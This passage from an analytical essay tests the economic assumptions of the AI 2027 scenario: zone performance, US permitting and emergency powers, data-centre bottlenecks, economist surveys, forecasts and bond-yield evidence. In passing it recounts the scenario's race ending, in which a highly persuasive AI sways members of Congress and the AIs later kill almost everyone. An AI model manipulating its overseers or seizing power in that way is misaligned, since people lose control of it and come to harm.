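The World Bank's *Special Economic Zones* (2017), which uses the same data, reports that the best zones grew fastest in their early years and then slowed. Tax breaks and national "one-stop shops", where a firm can get all its permits from one office, made little difference. Frick and colleagues warn that such an office may exist officially but not work well. Zones did better if they were large, near a big city, and in a country that already had industry and easy access to rich markets. Zones that aimed at high technology grew more slowly than zones that made simpler goods.

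The full record is probably worse, because the sample leaves out zones that never attracted a firm. It also leaves out zones larger than 1,000 hectares, which excludes Shenzhen and perhaps any zone on the scale of those in AI 2027. Light is a poor measure of growth at a factory that becomes more productive without adding lamps, as a robot plant might. None of the zones had a $10 trillion company as its main customer. The study therefore gives little idea of how fast a zone could grow in the best case, but it is better evidence that special rules alone seldom produce fast growth.

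A superintelligence could deal with some of the reasons special economic zones fail. The World Bank reviewed 37 of its own projects that supported zones. In the projects since 1995, poor technical designs and weak management often kept governments from finishing roads and power supplies within the planned four to six years. Good planning would help with that, but it would help less with buying land, which caused trouble in the earlier projects and depends on owners and courts.

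### The rules an American zone would have to override

The best-known source of delay is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of what they do or approve. *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026), from the environmental group Clean Air Task Force, describes three levels of review. Routine actions get a categorical exclusion, which takes days or weeks. An environmental assessment has a legal limit of one year. Projects likely to have significant effects need an environmental impact statement. The median time for statements finished in 2024 was 2.2 years, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025).

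However, according to the White House's *New Data Shows Biden-Harris Administration Improved Speed of Federal Permitting* (2025), impact statements make up only about 1% of reviews, and 39% of the statements completed between 2021 and 2024 took two years or less. A fast-growing zone would need a lot of new energy construction, and CATF (2026) finds that agencies overwhelmingly use exclusions for energy projects.

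NEPA also applies only where a federal agency is involved, for example by providing land, money or a permit, so a private factory on private land may not need a review. Alexander's idea of giving the AIs a stretch of desert would probably trigger one, since the federal government owns much of the American desert, but federal land is mostly exempt from local zoning.

| Rule | Usual delay | Who could lift it |
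|---|---|---|
| Federal environmental review | Days to more than two years | The president can tell agencies to shorten it; a full exemption needs Congress |
| Air permit for a large source of pollution | Up to a year by law, once the application is complete | Congress; states issue most of the permits |
| Zoning and building permits | Weeks to years | Cities, counties and state legislatures |
| Grid connection | Often years | Utilities and state regulators, with a federal commission overseeing most high-voltage lines |
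| Wage, safety and union law | None, but it limits how a plant operates | Congress, and states for their own laws |
| Liability for injuries | None, but it makes firms cautious | States; Congress could override them |

The president has some emergency powers over these rules. The Labor Department can relax federal safety standards for national defence, but it must hold a hearing to do so for more than six months. The Energy Department can order a power plant to keep running in an emergency, even if doing so breaks environmental limits. These powers are narrow and temporary, and none would let a president cancel a county's zoning.

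Federal reviews have been getting easier even without a special economic zone. The National Law Review describes guidance that lets a developer pay the expected cost of a review in return for a shorter deadline. It also covers the Supreme Court's *Seven County* ruling that agencies need not study the effects of other projects separate in time or place.

Congress could go much further. In 2005 it let the Secretary of Homeland Security waive any law that would slow the building of barriers on the Mexican border, and left the courts very little power to intervene. A single statute could therefore create something like AI 2027's zones. But the first Trump administration used the waiver repeatedly and still finished only about 450 miles of barrier in four years, mostly where older barriers already stood. In Texas it had to buy land from private owners or take them to court, because the Constitution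 requires the government to pay for property it takes and no statute can waive that.

Getting the votes for a waiver might also be hard. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the zones open during a presidential primary season, when most of the public wants AI to stop and OpenBrain's net approval is about −20%. A waiver is more believable in the race ending, because by then the most powerful members of Congress talk directly to Agent-5, which is very persuasive. But judges and county boards would also have to cooperate, and the scenario leaves them out.

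### The Defense Production Act

The government in AI 2027 relies on the Defense Production Act of 1950 when it wants to move quickly. The Act lets the president require American companies to accept orders for national defence and fill them before other orders. Companies have some protection from being sued if this makes them break other contracts. The Act also lets the government lend money, subsidise factories and promise to buy what they make.

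In a robot build-up, the government could use the Defense Production Act to put the zones first in the queue, even if an American supplier had already promised a year's worth of bearings to other customers. But the Act doesn't suspend environmental, zoning or labour law, and it doesn't apply to a reducer maker in Japan or China. It also no longer allows the government to seize property, because Congress let that part expire in 1953, a year after the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from taking over the steel mills.

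The scenario's plan to take data centres from OpenBrain's rivals therefore goes well beyond how presidents normally use the Act. AI 2027 concedes in a footnote that this would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the companies' chief executives resisted, and suggests buying them off. Both points probably hold for gearbox makers too.

Priority orders under the Defense Production Act only move a shortage from one buyer to another. President Biden invoked the Act in June 2022 to increase production of transformers, which change the voltage of electricity. Three years later, buyers of large transformers waited an average of 128 weeks, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie.

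### Data centres as a test

Data-centre building in 2025 and 2026 is the nearest current example of what AI 2027 describes. The buyers are rich and in a hurry, and both the Biden and Trump administrations wanted them to succeed. In January 2025 Biden ordered agencies to lease federal sites for AI data centres. In July Trump replaced that order with a broader one, which told agencies to look for exclusions from environmental review for projects that need more than 100 megawatts. That month the Energy Department also chose four of its own sites for development.

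Neither order could provide a grid connection. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that power plants that opened in 2023 had typically requested a connection about five years earlier. Large customers face a separate queue, and in 2024 the utility Dominion Energy said that big new data centres in northern Virginia might wait up to seven years. States and utilities have traditionally handled customer connections, so in October 2025 the Energy Secretary asked the federal commission that regulates power lines to take a larger role.

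Some developers avoided the queue for a grid connection by generating their own electricity. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has its own gas plant. xAI installed as many as 35 gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis before the county issued an air permit for 15 of them in July 2025. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency confirmed that turbines like these need permits even if they are portable. By then they had been supplying the data centre for well over a year, so a company willing to risk a fine or a lawsuit can sometimes move faster than the law allows.

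Developers who avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power still have to wait for equipment, and a government can't shorten that wait by waiving a rule. At the end of 2025, orders and reservations at GE Vernova, one of the three main makers of large gas turbines, stretched into 2029. Smaller turbines, engines and fuel cells were easier to get but usually cost more to run.

Local opposition has slowed projects too. Data Center Watch, a research project that follows these disputes, counted $98 billion of data-centre projects that opponents blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025. Many of these projects were only delayed, some developers moved to another county, and total spending kept rising. On this evidence, permits and power connections determine where companies build and add months or years to particular sites, but they have not stopped a very well-funded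 boom.

Robot factories should be easier to permit and power than data centres in some ways. A car plant needs tens of megawatts, while the largest AI data centres need a gigawatt or more. A car plant that OpenBrain converts already has its zoning, its grid connection and most of its permits, so the first few months of the build-up in AI 2027 would avoid much of the difficulty. The difficulty would come later, in permitting and connecting new factories and in supplying the roughly 12 gigawatts that a year's output of robots would use.

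### Approval and building in China

China could supply that power much sooner. It added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States added about 50. Much of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which on average produce well below their capacity, but the difference is still very large.

Chinese law gives officials 60 days to decide on a full environmental report. The American median of 2.2 years includes the time it takes to write the report, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The gap is clearer in finished projects. Developers proposed SunZia, a power line from New Mexico to Arizona, in 2006 and began building it in 2023. China often plans and completes much larger lines within a few years. Chinese local officials also have strong reasons to approve factories, and the state owns all urban land. Tesla's Shanghai plant, built in eight months,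 benefited from both.

China has less delay to remove, so it would gain less than America from waiving rules, and it would probably also start building sooner. If rules and electricity were the main limits in 2028, the Chinese zones in AI 2027 should grow faster than the American ones, but the scenario has the two countries building up together.

### Dourado's argument and the reply from rivalry

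The economist Eli Dourado made the broadest version of the argument about rules in his January 2023 essay *Heretical Thoughts on AI*, more than two years before AI 2027. He argued that AI might change daily life as much as the internet has and still do little for economic growth. Online video, for example, changed how people spend their evenings but made little difference to national productivity.

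Growth depends heavily on a few very large sectors, including housing, energy, transport and health, which Dourado singled out. In his view, a lack of intelligence is not their main constraint. An AI can design a cheaper block of flats, but the city still has to approve it. It can plan a power line, but every landowner and agency along the route can object. Even with better software for aircraft or medicines, regulators still require evidence of safety. Unless the rules change, most of the gains will not be realised.

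AI might also make some of these disputes worse. A developer could use it to write a 1,000-page application overnight, and neighbours could use it to write equally long objections. Cheaper legal work speeds up approval only if the law favours the side that wants to build.

AI 2027 partly agrees with Dourado. Even in its race ending, new medicines get through the American drug regulator at "unprecedented (but still excruciatingly slow) speed". AI 2027 disagrees about factories, which it moves into special economic zones, and the distinction is reasonable. Dourado's sectors serve the public directly, and the people who object to a building or a drug are often the ones who would have to live with it. A robot factory in a remote area has fewer neighbours and sells mostly to other factories, but it would still need a great deal of energy, which is one of the sectors Dourado lists.

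The other reply is that some government will always want the factories. Binder accepts that regulation will slow deployment, but argues that an American state that keeps robots out will lose them to a neighboring state. He adds that if the United States refused and China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Even if the two agreed to refuse, every other country would have a reason to defect.

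The history of zones supports his view that governments compete to attract factories by offering them better terms. There were 176 zones in 47 countries in 1986 and 3,500 in 130 countries by 2006, according to figures cited by Frick and colleagues. Chinese officials were so keen on industrial parks that the country had nearly 7,000 by 2004, and the central government then cut the number to 1,568 in two years.

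But the same history shows that a willing government doesn't guarantee much. Most of those 3,500 zones were not next to a city like Hong Kong. A country that approved everything immediately would still need ports, power, suppliers and skilled workers, and most places that already have these also have many rules. Texas and the coastal provinces of China might offer both these and quick approval, which would leave only a few candidates for Binder's "someone".

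Rivalry also takes time to work. A company has to lose patience with one state, negotiate with another and start again on a new site, and a legislature usually changes its laws only after factories have gone elsewhere. Binder can ignore this because he is asking whether an industrial explosion would happen at all, and he describes a few years of delay as a rounding error. In AI 2027 the whole build-up takes about six months, so a one-year delay would move the production of a million robots a month from the end of 2028 to the end of 2029.

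## Forecasts, surveys and asset prices

Researchers have asked economists how much very capable AI would speed up growth, but not how many robots it would build. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with excellent records, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. It covered AI-driven growth in general, not AI 2027.

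### Growth if AI becomes very capable

Respondents forecast American growth first using their own expectations about AI, and then assuming that AI progress by 2030 had been slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can work in any home or factory. A task counts only if AI can do it as cheaply and reliably as people do now. The scenarios describe what AI can do, and respondents had to judge how quickly firms would use it.

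The table gives median forecasts of yearly growth. The ranges in brackets run from the median respondent's 10th percentile to the median respondent's 90th.

| Group | 2025–2029, own view of AI | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, own view of AI | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% (1.2–5.5%) | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) |
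| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% (2.0–6.0%) | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) |

On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, the moderate one 47% and the slow one 39%. The 3.5% annual growth they forecast for the late 2040s would double the economy in 20 years, and the 5.3% forecast by AI experts would double it in a little over 13. Even the top of the AI experts' range is about a tenth of the 95% annual growth that AI 2027 implies. A few respondents expected much faster growth, and Karger and colleagues cut off anything above 10% when they pooled the forecasts.

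The figures for 2025–2029 are weaker evidence than they look, because they average five years and rapid AI might arrive only in the last of them. If the economy grew by 2.5% in each of the first four years, it would have to grow by 6.6% in the fifth to average 3.3%. AI 2027's 95% growth in that one year would bring the average to nearly 17%. The forecasts for the late 2040s don't have this problem, because the capable robots would have existed for 15 years or more by then. The median economist still expects a growth rate that the United States last sustained for a decade in the 1990s.

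In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same study, economists explained their forecasts by citing the long lags that followed electricity and the personal computer, ageing populations, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants and robot factories. Several pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. The most optimistic fifth of respondents expected AI to make scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles, and some doubted that GDP would still be a meaningful measure.

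Cunningham had argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues found the opposite for long-run forecasts, where most of the disagreement was about what very capable AI would do to the economy. So an economist who accepted AI 2027's dates for superintelligence would not necessarily accept its forecast of rapid industrial growth.

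The sample has weaknesses. About 3% of the 4,866 experts contacted by Karger and colleagues completed the survey. Only two of the economists who responded came from the group of well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates, and the respondents were younger and more European than the people invited. Reweighting for experience and region made little difference to the results.

A harder problem is that respondents may not have followed the scenario through. If robots could do any factory job as cheaply as a person, Binder's tables suggest that output could eventually double every year or so. Growth would then be as low as 3.5% only if something lasting held it back, such as regulation, war or a choice to consume rather than reinvest. The economists named several such obstacles, but few economists can have worked out how much each would reduce growth. Their forecasts are good evidence of what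 people who know the history of growth find believable, but much weaker evidence of how an economy with no precedent would behave.

### Forecasts about robots

Most forecasts of robot sales don't assume anything close to superintelligence. Bank of America expects humanoid shipments to rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030, according to Fortune (2026). The 2030 figure is more than twice IDC's forecast for that year, but still a tenth of the rate in AI 2027. The 2026 figure already looks high, since Counterpoint counted just over 38,000 in the first nine months.

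Denain and Rivière partnered with Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, to release a series of forecasting questions with their report. The table shows estimates for robotics questions that the user who announced the series made on Metaculus in December 2026.

| Question | Estimate | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Will an organisation or state launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 80% | 31 |
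| By what date could a general-purpose robot put up a small house without help? | August 2032 | 16 |
| What share of the world's high-precision reducers will Chinese makers ship by the end of 2030? | 67% | 11 |
| How many robotics companies will reach a value of over $100 billion before 2032? | 4.5 | 15 |
| Will armed forces deploy at least 5,000 robot dogs in a conflict zone before 2031? | 50% | 85 |
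| Will Russian or Ukrainian forces deploy a million unmanned ground vehicles in one year before 2031? | 25% | 53 |

These forecasters expect the money to arrive well before robots have the abilities. $500 billion would buy 20 million robots at $25,000 each, more than a year's output at AI 2027's rate, though much of the money would go on factories. But the forecasters don't expect a robot to build a house until more than three years after AI 2027's zones fill up with robot-built factories. In Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*, 19 forecasters settled on August 2030 for that much smaller job.

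No question in the table covers how many robots the world will make, but an older one comes closer. In Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), 23 forecasters estimated in October 2025 that makers would sell about 3.5 million humanoids for housework before 2031. Production of a million robots a month would pass that total in under four months if all of them were humanoids.

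All of these estimates blend futures with and without superintelligence, so they can't show what the forecasters would expect if it arrived in 2028. The groups are also small, with fewer than 20 forecasters on several questions.

### What interest rates should do

Asset prices reflect the views of many more people, and those people lose money when they are wrong. People have less reason to save today if they expect to be far richer, or dead, in ten years. If many investors came to expect either, borrowers would have to offer higher real interest rates (rates after inflation) to attract their savings. In January 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this reasoning to conclude that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, also worked on the growth survey.

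The standard formula for the real interest rate r, with a term for catastrophe, is

r = ρ + p + γg

Here ρ is people's impatience, p is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills them, g is the expected growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. Suppose ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and people expect 2% growth and no catastrophe. The interest rate is then 3%. If they expected growth to average 20% a year over the life of a bond, it would be 21%. If they expected 2% growth and a 5% yearly risk of extinction, it would be 8%. Uncertainty about growth lowers the interest rate, because people save more when they are unsure of their future income.

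Few investors would be certain of either outcome, so a more useful case is one in which they think there is a chance q that money will be worthless to them within T years, because they are either dead or so rich that a bond makes no difference. A bond that matures after T years is then useful only in the remaining futures, and buyers will pay a fraction 1 − q of its former price. Its yearly yield rises by

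−ln(1 − q) / T

For a ten-year bond, a 10% chance of the AI 2027 scenario adds about one percentage point to the yield, and a 50% chance adds nearly seven. In 2025 the US government's ten-year inflation-linked bonds yielded about 2%. This makes it unlikely that investors widely believed in AI 2027, though they could have given it a small chance. If the yield would have been 1.5% without AI, the extra half point would correspond to a chance of about 5%.

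The argument depends on interest rates following expected growth in practice. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) report in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish compared countries and found higher medium-term real rates where people expected faster growth and where growth was in fact faster. Earlier studies, several of which used shorter-term rates, had found a weak or negative relationship.

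The firms building AI 2027's robot economy would compete for funds, which should also push interest rates up, even if that economy reinvests most of its output and so people do not consume much more in 2028.

Tyler Cowen, whose low growth estimate rests partly on slow institutions, makes the argument more bluntly. He asks people who expect AI to end in catastrophe whether they are betting against the stock market. They usually reply that they would not live to spend the winnings. AI 2027 suggests another reply, which is that anyone who bet against shares would lose money until nearly the end. Its stock market rises 30% in 2026, and in its race ending Wall Street is investing trillions in robots about two years before the AIs kill almost everyone.

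Interest rates make a better test than share prices because expecting either great wealth or catastrophe pushes rates up. A trader who expected either could also profit a few years beforehand, if other investors came to expect it too. The main reason to doubt the test is that most bond traders may never have considered such outcomes, and the few who take them seriously may not have enough money to move the market.

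### Bond yields around new AI models

Andrews and Farboodi, economists at MIT and Cornell, measured how US bond yields moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They cite AI 2027 among works that raise the risk of extinction, but do not test its timetable. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The first version of their paper, which covered releases in 2023 and 2024, also found that yields fell.

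They separated good news about AI progress from bad by checking whether Metaculus forecasters had moved their date for general AI earlier or later around each release. Yields fell mainly around the releases where forecasters moved the date earlier. The interest-rate argument predicts the opposite if investors expect AI to bring great wealth or catastrophe.

In a simple model with γ set at 2, the average release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. The growth effect is hard to believe, because if every effect had lasted, 30 releases would have cut expected growth by about 1.5 points, most of the roughly 2% that Americans are used to. Ten-year Treasury yields were around 4% at the beginning and end of the period, so either the falls in yields faded or something else offset them.

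Andrews and Farboodi describe other explanations that are compatible with faster growth:

- AI may enrich people who own shares while the people whose saving sets bond prices expect to consume less.
- Wealthy households may save much of what they gain from AI, and so buy more bonds.
- Faster growth would make it easier for the government to repay its debt. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* estimates that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth would make that debt worth $1.3 trillion more and, if markets fully priced this in, lower yields by about 0.7 points.

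In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren finds that bond yields fall around releases of closed models but rise around releases of models that anyone can download. This suggests that bond investors consider who will profit from AI as well as how capable it is.

The repayment explanation fits modest gains from AI better than it fits the scenario in AI 2027. An investor who gave a 10% chance to abundance or extinction within ten years should want about one percentage point more in yield, which would more than cancel the 0.7 points. Bond investors therefore seem to treat AI as a serious economic force without pricing in an industrial explosion by 2028. Technology companies' spending suggests higher expectations. Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2026 paper by Wachter and Wachter, which argues that the companies' investment makes sense only if they expect high economic growth,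 though with great uncertainty.

### The fall in AI shares

The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 5.5% on 5 November 2026, closing about 12% below its October record. In *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, Reuters attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm election victory would slow data centre construction.

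The fall in share prices is weak evidence for critics of AI 2027. Shares can fall because investors expect lower profits or because the interest rate they use to value those profits has risen. AI could also transform industry while competition passed most of the gains to customers rather than to shareholders. The fall matters more for the scenario's dates, because companies that find it harder to raise money will build fewer data centres, and AI 2027 depends on computing power continuing to grow quickly.

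Robot companies' share prices are no better a guide to the speed of industrial change. Unitree's shares rose 460% when it went public in August 2026, even though its founder, Wang Xingxing, was saying that the industry's breakthrough might still be years away (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from*).

### The authors' revised dates

The year a forecaster considers most likely can come well before their median, as it did for AI 2027's authors. For example, someone might give AI a 15% chance of arriving in 2027, more than in any other year, but only a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

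Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when the scenario appeared, and by late 2025 he was saying "around 2030". In July 2026 his median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox. He seems to have moved his dates later and then earlier again, though these are not all forecasts of the same event. His colleague Thomas Larsen has a median of 2030 for superintelligence, which Kokotajlo told Lawfare was later than he himself expected. In July 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system was November 2030.

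A later date makes the robot build-up easier, because ordinary growth continues in the meantime. Denain and Rivière project that humanoid production will reach 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 and double every nine months. If that continued, production would reach about 500,000 a year at the end of 2028 and 1.3 million at the end of 2029. Making a million humanoids a month would then require a ninefold increase, compared with a 60-fold increase from the 2027 rate. At five times the growth rate of wartime fighter production, that would take about five months rather than ten. Critics who argue only that AI will arrive two years late therefore weaken their own case about how fast factories can expand.

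### AI 2040

The delay in *AI 2040: Plan A* depends on a deal between the United States and China. The AI Futures Project says superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. Kokotajlo and his co-authors estimate a 5 to 20% chance that governments will follow anything like their plan.

The biggest change for industry is that very fast growth no longer depends on superintelligence. The economy grows by about 85% a year in 2032–33, doubling in just over 13 months. In the mid-2030s governments pause AI at a level where it is better, faster and cheaper than top human experts. They limit growth to one doubling a year by capping computing power, and countries can trade their allowances. Robots build blocks of flats. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and a citizens' dividend supports the rest. In the growth survey, by contrast, the median economist expected that 55% of American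 adults would still be working or looking for work in 2050 if AI progress was rapid.

AI 2040 drops the assumption that was hardest to defend in AI 2027, that superintelligent managers would work about five times as fast as wartime ones. It allows several years for the build-up instead of about six months, which brings it much closer to Binder, who also expects the transition to take years. The remaining difficulty is political, because a government would have to let robots replace nearly all workers within a decade while also enforcing a limit on growth.

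James Pethokoukis, who argues for faster growth in his newsletter Faster, Please!, writes in *Superintelligence soon* (2026) that even for readers who accept the technology, "the economic argument isn't great". He adapts a courtroom rule that a jury may disregard everything a witness says after one material lie. He suggests that readers can reasonably treat a whole scenario as absurd if one of its key premises is plainly absurd.

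The rule is too harsh for a scenario in which some parts can be wrong and others right. If the economy grew by 10% instead of 85%, Kokotajlo's worry about losing control of AI would be just as serious. The rule is fairer to AI 2040's economic policies, since a country growing at 10% would have little need for a cap of one doubling a year and far less money for a citizens' dividend. Pethokoukis is not an economist, but he is enthusiastic about growth, so he has little reason to dismiss a forecast merely because it is optimistic.

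### Patel and Erdil in November 2026

Two people who had argued against parts of AI 2027 gave new forecasts in November 2026. Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his forecast largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics.

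Mathematics is an unusually favourable case because a computer can check a proof in hours and nobody has to build anything. Patel's change of mind is a reason to take AI 2027's dates for AI research more seriously, but it is weaker evidence about factories. In 2025 he expected a gap of about 12 years between superintelligence and a robot economy that could carry on without people, and faster progress in mathematics does not by itself shorten that gap.

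Ege Erdil, one of the best-known critics of the software-first story, expects growth to come from automation across the whole economy. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on 27 November, he gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. AI 2027's robot boom depends on such an explosion happening close to that date. Erdil's two forecasts are consistent if he expects the physical economy to lag well behind the AI, or if he simply thinks an early explosion is unlikely.
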